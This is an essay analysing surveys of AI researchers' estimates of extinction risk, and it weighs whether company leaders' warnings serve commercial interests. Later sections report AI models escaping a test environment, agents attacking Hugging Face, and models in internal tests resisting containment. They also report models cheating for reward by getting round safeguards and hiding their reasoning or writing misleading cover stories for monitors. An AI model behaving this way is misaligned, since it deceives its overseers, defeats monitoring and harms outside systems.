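Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many questions reflect the outlook of people who already fear a catastrophe, and that some require respondents to assume that human-level machines will exist. By declining, he also kept his own, presumably lower, estimates out of the results, which is one way non-response bias can arise.

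The assumption Dietterich dislikes is in the long-run question but not in the three extinction questions. The mean answer was 9 per cent for an extremely bad long-run outcome and 16.2 per cent for the broad extinction question, with the same median for both. If the assumption had inflated people's answers, the long-run question should have produced the higher figures. The most likely reason for the difference in means is that respondents had to divide 100 per cent between good and bad outcomes in the long-run question, while the extinction question mentioned only the disaster.

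Dietterich is therefore right that how the team asks affects the answers, though he was wrong about where. The effect raises the mean without changing the median, so it seems to be strongest among the most worried respondents.

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median answer to the loss-of-control question was 10 per cent, twice that of the broad question, and the same thing had happened in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but random groups of this size should not differ so much if everyone reasons consistently. The median may have been higher because describing the cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

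The gap between the two groups is also smaller than it looks from the medians. Of those who got the broad question, 47 per cent gave at least 10 per cent, compared with 51 per cent of those who got the loss-of-control question. People like round numbers, so few answers fall between 5 and 10 per cent. This four-point difference therefore doubled the median from 5 to 10 per cent, because it moved the share answering 10 or more from just under half to just over half.

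Forecasts of dates are much less stable. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take before machines had a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the chance of this happening by fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi called the results "full of contradictions", which is a fair description of the forecasts about timing.

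Some of those forecasts have already proved wrong. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the 2023 results, reports that respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics. The mathematical results of 2026 have shown that estimate to be far too long. Anyone who thinks the danger from AI depends on how fast it improves therefore has reason to suspect that the respondents underestimated the danger too, though the error doesn't prove it.

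The team behind the 2022 forecasting tournament found the largest known framing effect when it asked college graduates about the chance of extinction from AI. Some graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were lower than the others' by a factor of almost a million, which would turn 5 per cent into about 1 in 20 million.

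AI Impacts replies that somebody who means one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest, so 5 per cent is probably not just a careless way of writing "practically never". But nobody seems to have tried the lightning version on AI researchers, so many of them may still have no number in mind before they see the question, and choose one that suits the scale they are given.

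### Who pays for the survey?

Two funders with close ties to effective altruism, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the research. Grace and colleagues also thank the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, and Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to work on AI risk, in their acknowledgements.

Grace replies that money for such surveys is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents to reduce bias. The first point is not very reassuring, since the money may be easy to find because donors who fear AI want to know what researchers think. A better defence is that the team registered its analysis plan in advance and published the questions and anonymised answers, so a critic could find out if it had distorted the calculations to suit its funders.

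Funding could still affect which questions the team asks. People who considered extinction a fantasy would be unlikely to write three questions about it. They might also have asked about the probability of several other disasters, and readers could then have seen whether AI researchers consider 5 per cent high.

### How other groups answer

In 2019 a different team asked the long-run question of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, the same two that ESPAI used in 2022. Of the 2,652 people they contacted, 524 took part, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2 per cent. That is less than half the ESPAI figure for 2016 and 2022, though the population was much the same and the response rate slightly higher. This suggests that the median for ordinary researchers is uncertain by a factor of at least two.

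Other teams did not ask for probabilities. In 2022, 36 per cent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72 per cent of 216 computer science professors were optimistic about where AI would end up. These results are compatible with ESPAI, in which most respondents were optimistic but many still saw a serious risk.

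In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest to forecast threats to humanity, experts and superforecasters answered a narrower question, about literal extinction from AI by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 per cent among the 88 superforecasters who answered, 3 per cent among AI experts, 2 per cent among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75 per cent among 15 general specialists in existential risk. The AI experts were a small group, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for their median runs from about 0.5 to 10 per cent, so their answer is consistent with ESPAI's.

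People who have made AI risk their cause give much higher estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in existential risk and AI safety answered a survey before a summit on the subject. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and their mean was 34 per cent. They also expected AGI early, and the median year by which they gave it an even chance of arriving was 2033.

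The Harvard audience gave even higher probabilities than ESPAI's respondents. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent range, and the mean was 50.5 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges to choose from, and AI had advanced a good deal in the two years since the 2023 wave.

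| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI authors, ESPAI 2023 | Extinction or disempowerment, no time limit | 5% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% |

The highest median in the table is more than a hundred times the lowest. Some of this gap comes from differences in the questions, since extinction by 2100 is less likely than extinction *or* disempowerment at any time. But the safety leaders were also given a deadline of 2100, and their median was five times that of the ESPAI respondents, who were given no deadline. The questions can't explain that difference, though more than two years of progress in AI may explain part of it.

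Selection probably explains much of the rest. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to work on preventing one, or to spend an evening hearing about it, so they are in the sample partly because of their estimates. The same caution applies to any study that recruits specialists in AI risk. Among the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), nearly 99 per cent had worked on the subject for at least two years. These experts are well placed to compare one AI risk with another, but their average opinion is weak evidence of how worried AI researchers are in general.

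Specialists may also be more worried because they know the arguments better, which the tournament partly tested. Participants spent months exchanging arguments and had an incentive to persuade each other, yet the superforecasters stayed below 1 per cent. Their low estimates therefore can't be due only to unfamiliarity with the case for extinction risk, though the estimates could still be wrong.

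## What do AI researchers say worries them most?

Asking people how likely extinction is makes them think about it, even if they weren't already. In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) asked AI researchers to answer a more open question in their own words: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3 per cent named existential risk, while 11 per cent named malicious use. These results are compatible with ESPAI, in which the median researcher gave extinction or something comparably bad a 5 per cent chance.

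### The UCL survey

O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 articles on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing from an online archive. They emailed 99,516 of the articles' authors, chosen at random, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. They analysed 4,260 completed surveys, 3,718 of which included an answer to the open question.

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that includes everyone who started the survey. They used answers from only 4.3 per cent of those invited, compared with 15 per cent for ESPAI in 2023. They accept that people who like answering such questions were probably more likely to reply. Their sample is larger than ESPAI's but not necessarily more representative.

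The survey also covers a somewhat different group, including scientists from other fields who apply AI tools and social scientists who study AI. About 77 per cent of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and 71 per cent had doctorates. They came from 92 countries, though the survey was only in English.

The table shows ten of the categories into which the team sorted the answers.

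| Worry | Share of answers | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% | Deliberate harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Jobs | 7.1% | AI replacing human workers |
| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair results from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Whether AI follows human values and stays under control |
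| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

No single worry dominates among AI researchers. More of them named hype than existential risk, which gives some support to the view that the dangers of AI are exaggerated. But the hype category also includes exaggerated promises, so it's unclear how many respondents had doomsday predictions in mind.

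Seven per cent of researchers at firms named hype as a concern, compared with 4 per cent of those at universities. Researchers at firms were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. If companies were promoting fear of AI in 2024, many of their own researchers apparently did not share it.

Respondents were generally positive about AI, with 87 per cent saying that its benefits outweighed or roughly equalled its risks. Only 9 per cent said the risks were greater, compared with 28 per cent of the British public in a government survey the year before. The two groups agreed more about particular harms. Given a list of possible negative effects, both most often chose disinformation, the use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime.

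Researchers can think AI's benefits outweigh its risks and still have serious concerns. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao, Calice and Brossard, in which the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits. Only 21 per cent were simply positive.

### What counts as existential risk?

The 3 per cent figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. The researchers first tried software that groups texts by topic, but found it unhelpful, so they sorted the answers by hand. One of them read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories. The team discussed these, cut them to 51 and used them to sort all the valid answers, putting some in two or three categories.

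The answer "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" was classified as existential risk. An answer about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable was classified as disempowerment, although Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent loss of power over the future. An answer about leaving important decisions to AI without knowing whether it was aligned with human interests was classified as alignment and control.

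Between 4.0 and 10.4 per cent of the 3,718 people who answered, or about 150 to 390 people, gave an answer that fell into at least one of the categories of existential risk, alignment and control, advanced AI, and disempowerment. The total is 10.4 per cent if no answer fell into more than one of these categories, and 4.0 per cent if everyone in the three smaller categories was also in alignment and control.

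Another result suggests that the combined share for the AI-control categories is closer to the top of that range. The shares for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8 per cent, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25 per cent of answers mentioned at least one of them, so double counting inflated the sum only slightly. If the AI-control categories overlapped to a similar degree, their combined share would be just under 10 per cent, though they are close in meaning and may overlap more.

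The combined figure includes some people who don't fear a catastrophe. For example, one answer counted under advanced AI was "I think the most interesting one is AGI", and some worries about control are about systems people use today. But the figure leaves out anyone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a pandemic, because that would be counted under malicious use.

"Only 3 per cent" is therefore too low a figure for the share of researchers who worry most about losing control of AI. But even the highest possible combined figure is slightly below the share for malicious use alone. However we group the answers, about nine in ten researchers named a worry other than losing control.

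### How 5 per cent and 3 per cent can both be right

ESPAI's question measures how likely researchers think extinction is, while UCL's measures the share whose greatest worry is extinction. If 100 researchers each thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction but worried most about misuse, ESPAI's median would be 5 per cent and UCL's figure would be 0 per cent. If they instead put the chance at 0.1 per cent but found nothing else about AI troubling, ESPAI's median would fall to 0.1 per cent and UCL's figure would rise to 100 per cent.

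ESPAI measures how likely researchers think a catastrophe is, while the UCL survey measures what worries them most. Neither shows how many researchers worry about extinction at all. In the Responsible AI UK article *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL team explains that they valued the answers as evidence of how researchers see the risks, not as predictions.

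The real answers to ESPAI varied far more than in these examples. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which compares researchers' estimates with those of AI models, the middle 90 per cent of researchers' answers to the broad extinction question ran from 0 to 70 per cent. About one researcher in twenty therefore put the chance at 70 per cent or higher. If only people that worried named existential risk first, the UCL survey's figure would be close to what it was. The samples differ, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that both results could be true of the same population.

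It is still odd for a researcher to believe in a 5 per cent chance of extinction but name misinformation as their top worry. Someone who ranked the dangers of AI by expected deaths would put extinction well ahead, because a 5 per cent chance of it equals 400 million expected deaths.

Most people probably don't rank their worries like that. They worry about things they have seen, things that seem likely to happen soon, or things they could do something about. A driver may know that a crash could be fatal and still say that the worst thing about driving is the traffic. Researchers may also not hold the 5 per cent very firmly. The UCL result is some evidence for this, because it suggests that many researchers accept that AI could cause a catastrophe without thinking about it much from day to day.

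O'Donovan and colleagues object that probability surveys hide the uncertainty and diversity of opinion among scientists. A median on its own does, but the full range of answers, from 0 to 70 per cent, shows wide disagreement. UCL's question has a similar weakness, because asking for one worry doesn't show what people would have put second. If ESPAI's origins in a group concerned about existential risk are a reason for caution, so are the UCL team's own views. They describe their result as a "corrective" to the focus on long-term, speculative risks.

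Headline writers have simplified both results. Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity* presents the midpoint of widely varying answers as a shared belief, and leaves out that the question also covered disempowerment. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) implies that the other 97 per cent don't worry about existential risk, though the line under the headline correctly says that almost nobody ranks it as their top concern. The subtitle of the UCL team's own article, "Our survey suggests not", also goes too far.

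The UCL survey ended before companies released the first models trained to reason at length, and two years before the security incidents of 2026. People may well rank their worries differently now.

### Do the unconcerned know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field, a fellow at an AI safety programme in Cambridge, tested whether experts are unconcerned because they don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers, most of them from Field's fellowship.

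Field asked respondents how well they knew several ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of capable systems to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. Hinton's argument about control and Russell's coffee robot both depend on this idea. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The paper's summary gives 21 per cent as the share who "had heard of" it, which understates the experts' knowledge.

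Respondents also rated their agreement with nine statements. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks "are generally overstated". At least a fifth must therefore have agreed with both. Those answers are consistent, because someone can think the risks are exaggerated and still want researchers to be concerned about them.

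People tended to split into two camps over the statements. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool were more likely to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always switch them off. Others expected AI to become more like an agent that develops its own drives. The "tool" camp tended to know less about AI safety, and Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity rather than disagreement.

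The connection is weak, however. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means the two are unrelated. Familiarity therefore accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers (the square of −0.23). Familiarity had no statistically significant relationship with whether people thought researchers should be concerned.

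Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. That makes sense, because the idea explains why a system might resist. This was the strongest correlation with beliefs about risk, but at −0.30 it leaves about 91 per cent of the variation unexplained.

The ten or so safety researchers may account for part of these correlations. They know the terms from their work, and they were much more worried than everyone else. They could make up nearly half of the about 23 people in the sample who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. If so, the correlation would partly reflect that people who choose a career in AI safety are worried about AI.

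Field also ran a small experiment, a better test of cause and effect. Participants each read one of four randomly chosen passages. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. People became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

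This result doesn't support the idea that unconcerned experts would change their minds if somebody explained the problem to them. Some of them gave specific objections in their written comments. One called it naive to extrapolate from a trend on a graph, and another thought present methods would not lead to general AI at all. But the result doesn't show that arguments have no effect. The passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people, about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey.

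### What specialists fear

Researchers who work on a particular danger are much more likely to name it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Eighteen interviewees said that automated research would make other dangers worse by speeding up every kind of progress in AI. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain power that nobody else could match, and six worried that people would lose their jobs or become irrelevant. A person could have all of these concerns without expecting human extinction.

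The sample also makes agreement more likely. The interviewers invited 182 people, some found by searching for papers on terms such as "recursive self-improvement", others at workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The conversations lasted 40 to 60 minutes and were mostly about automated research, so it is unsurprising that far more people called it a major risk than volunteered anything similar in the UCL survey. The paper describes the interviewees as leading researchers, though five were doctoral students.

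In a later article about the interviews, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) writes that researchers at top AI companies worry about automating their own job "above all others". The published results support the weaker claim that researchers consider it among the most serious risks.

The interviews are more useful for showing why researchers disagree. Eleven interviewees worked or had worked for the companies with the most advanced models, and nine were academics. Most current company employees saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles.

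One doctoral student doubted that the language models of the time could produce ideas that transform a field. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened that doubt, at least for mathematics. Another objection was that AI systems may generate many ideas without being able to tell which are good. Proofs suit these systems because a computer can check them, but no such check exists for whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

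Some of the disagreement seems to reflect the attitudes of the people researchers work with. Company researchers said they often discussed recursive self-improvement at work and their leaders encouraged it. An academic said raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A professor from China said most people there considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and Chinese companies were more interested in applications.

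People at the companies thought they were better informed because they had seen how quickly the models improved. But several interviewees pointed out that believers are more likely to join these companies, and sceptics added that the companies have a financial reason to exaggerate what their systems can do. Academics also have an incentive to be critical, because their profession rewards it. We can't tell from the interviews which group is right. The people building the most advanced models were generally more confident about where the technology was going, which complicates O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that the researchers closest to it are the most uncertain.

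In June 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which the 272 specialists mentioned earlier assessed AI risks. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. According to MIT Sloan, the university's business school, the experts' estimates put catastrophic risks far above levels society normally tolerates.

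Those levels are very low, so someone could agree with the experts and still think that humanity will almost certainly survive. Britain's safety regulator, for example, generally regards a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. A 5 per cent chance of extinction spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times that limit.

The dangers the specialists described included people using AI to hack systems, design biological weapons or deploy autonomous weapons, and AI systems whose goals conflict with human goals. Deliberate misuse was also the most common worry in the UCL survey. The specialists and the ordinary researchers may therefore disagree more about how bad the danger could get than about where it comes from.

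### How many want AI to slow down?

Researchers' views on how fast AI should be developed also indicate how seriously they take the risks. In the UCL survey, four in ten respondents disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible and 29 per cent agreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). Those who disagreed might want development to stop or be content with the current speed.

About half of the respondents (51 per cent) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24 per cent disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 per cent compared with 1 per cent). Those who didn't believe AGI was inevitable were more likely to name hype as their main worry (10 per cent compared with 2 per cent).

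Field's survey asked when people should build AGI, which he defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Twenty-three per cent of respondents wanted it as soon as possible, and 28 per cent wanted it soon, but not as fast as possible. Another 42 per cent said "eventually, but not soon" and 7 per cent said never, so about half wanted to wait or never build it.

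In a survey that Sandle reported on 7 November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle presented this as a sign that unease about the pace of AI is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. Answers to ESPAI's question about speed suggest that this was already true in 2023.

Almost two years earlier, Field had also found that about half of his respondents favoured waiting. Readers would need to know who ran the later survey, whom they asked and how they worded the question before treating it as evidence of a shift. The phrase "slowing or stopping" also covers both people who want a little more caution and people who want the work to end.

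## What do AI companies' leaders and staff say, and does it serve them?

Many people who build AI for a living, including several heads of leading companies, say it could kill everyone. Critics often make two accusations together, that people at these companies don't mean their warnings and that the warnings serve the companies' interests. There is little evidence for the first accusation and a good deal more for the second, especially where company leaders go on to propose what governments should do.

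### What the heads of the companies have said

Elon Musk told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014 that people were "summoning the demon" with AI. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said AI would "probably, most likely lead to the end of the world", though there would be great companies in the meantime. Musk and Altman co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, seven years before it had a popular product.

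Demis Hassabis founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 online interview, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. Hassabis has been more guarded. He signed the May 2023 statement on extinction, and told The Guardian that October that the world must take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change.

In 2016, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on accidents, as Semafor notes. Amodei later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25 per cent chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include outcomes well short of everyone dying. Musk has put the risk as high as 20 per cent.

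These dates are hard to reconcile with the idea that companies invented the fear to sell chatbots. But people can have a financial interest before they have a product. Altman and Musk presented OpenAI as a safer developer of the technology than a company like Google, which helped them recruit researchers and raise money.

### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. The statement's 1,171 signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Google's head of AI safety and alignment, and Amodei and several of his co-founders.

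The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was a real risk of "capability development" accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. One such tool would be a reliable way to check that a competitor who had promised to slow down was doing so.

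They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

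The statement does not mention extinction, so we can't tell from it how many of the signatories fear it. But many employees of competing companies take loss of control seriously enough to sign a joint statement about it. They may also have had a commercial reason to want predictable rules, which companies can plan for more easily than sudden orders. According to Nolan, export controls had just forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of another.

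### September 2026

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he was leaving Anthropic, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon, 27, had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Five days later the posts had 169 million views.

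Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, as Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, according to Constantin (2026) in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. If Marks is right, it matters less that Coxon was not senior, which Ball found odd in someone who had started such a panic. But nobody has published a survey of staff by rank, so the only evidence is Marks's own statement.

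Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it". He wrote that most people could then die.

On 10 September, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, rejected an Anthropic researcher's warning about AI. According to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), he told a defence conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" of fears about unemployment and the destruction of humanity. He expected the free market, cooperation within the industry and engagement with the government to limit any harm.

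Michael was not neutral, because he had helped lead the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. The talks broke down when the company insisted on extra safeguards for military use of its models. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a threat to the US supply chain, and Anthropic sued. Unlike LeCun and Marcus, Michael gave no technical argument in his reported remarks.

Computer security specialists took a middle position. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents", and that better security might be a more attainable goal than alignment. Hall notes that existing defences are designed for human attackers, who have to sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne warned that 10,000 agents working together would eventually "figure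 out a way".

Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". On 12 September he published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower AI development (summarised from The New York Times in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

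That would be a disaster, but far short of extinction. Amodei's essay is more specific than Hubinger's estimate and easier to check, because readers will know within a year or so whether anything like that disaster has happened.

At the end of September, Reuters reported on video testimonies that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, had collected from current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10 per cent or more and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Other participants said their fears were sincere and not marketing, and their employers celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution. Palisade sought worried employees, so the videos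 can't show how common the worry is.

### Doubts about unreleased models

By November, debate inside the companies had shifted to unreleased models. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed the strongest of these models could be released safely. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. The sources said the models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix this, while others thought the companies should stop training new models altogether.

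The sources said that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, also teaches capable models to cheat for a higher score, sometimes by getting round safeguards. They also said that the written reasoning people use to monitor models has become less reliable, as the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning completely or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors.

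Anonymous sources can be more candid than named ones, but they are harder to check. Mills does not report how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these doubts, and the sources may be more worried than most. But they were hardly following a publicity plan, since some accused their own executives of being out of touch with the dangers and feared those executives would choose profits over safety.

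OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The second point is a sensible objection to one proposed solution, in which companies would keep their best models to themselves and sell only products based on them. That would reduce misuse by outsiders, but do little about a model that attacks other systems from inside the company. It would also leave a few companies with sole use of the most powerful AI, an outcome that makes critics suspicious.

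### How a warning can pay

The simplest commercial benefit of warning about extinction is advertising. Serazio argues that saying a technology could end the human species makes it sound powerful. Serazio also points out that Musk and others gave much the same warning in the March 2023 letter, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars more. The warnings have evidently not scared investors away.

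Warnings about AI's dangers may even help to attract investors. In August, Anthropic was preparing to tell investors that it saw over $30 trillion in potential revenue. Anyone who believes that figure must also believe that AI will take over a large part of the world's work, which is already some way towards believing that it could be dangerous.

Ball is more concerned with authority. He argues that technology companies have cultivated the myth of brilliant men who create things nobody else can understand, so the public relies on these men to say how dangerous their creations are and what to do about them. But he thinks they now seem to believe the myth themselves, so his criticism doesn't depend on their lying.

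Warnings can also lead to regulation that protects established companies. If a government required every developer to pay for a $20 million safety audit, a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the audit, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half. A limit on the speed of progress would have a similar effect, making it easier for whoever was ahead at the time to stay ahead.

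Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing manifestos by technology executives, applies this argument to Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He observes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He therefore gave up little by proposing it, though that doesn't make pacing a bad idea.

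The last benefit is delay. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies have found a better method, which is to make present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small beside a future apocalypse. He notes that by September 2023 the president of the European Commission was repeating the extinction statement's language, and that she later pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

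Biddle (2026) makes a related complaint in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real danger of war between nuclear powers. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objected in a 2023 interview with The Guardian that the people signing the warnings were the ones who could pause AI if they wanted to.

### What marketing would look like

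Most of the companies that earn the most from AI have played down the fear of extinction, though we would expect them to spread it if it helped sell AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who has perhaps gained more from the boom than anyone, has compared AI to a microwave oven.

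However, these companies had other products to sell, while OpenAI and Anthropic needed investors to believe in a technology that didn't exist yet. The comparison shows that a company can get very rich from AI without frightening anyone, but it doesn't rule out that fear was useful to start-ups.

Advertisements are another clue, because they show what companies pay to tell the public. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes of efficiency and of empowering entrepreneurs. The commercials show people using AI to organise a book club or write a child's fan letter. None of this makes AI sound capable of causing human extinction, though companies may tell investors something different.

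Kayser-Bril considers it damning that even the nuclear industry never exaggerated the risk of catastrophe to attract support. But this could equally count against his theory. If warning that your product might kill people were a good way to avoid regulation, some other industry would probably have discovered it by now. The tactic also had mixed results in Europe. Companies did want a weaker AI Act, as Kayser-Bril says, but the final law gave developers of the most capable general-purpose models duties that were not in the Commission's original proposal.

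The timing of the warnings is harder to interpret. Altman's became much milder as OpenAI grew. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, he said "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and his 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence does not mention extinction. That was an odd time to drop the warnings if he had been using fear to sell ChatGPT. A more cynical explanation is that the fear helped him raise money and recruit idealists when OpenAI was a small non-profit, and became a nuisance once he had customers. His statements fit this explanation about as well as they fit an honest change of mind.

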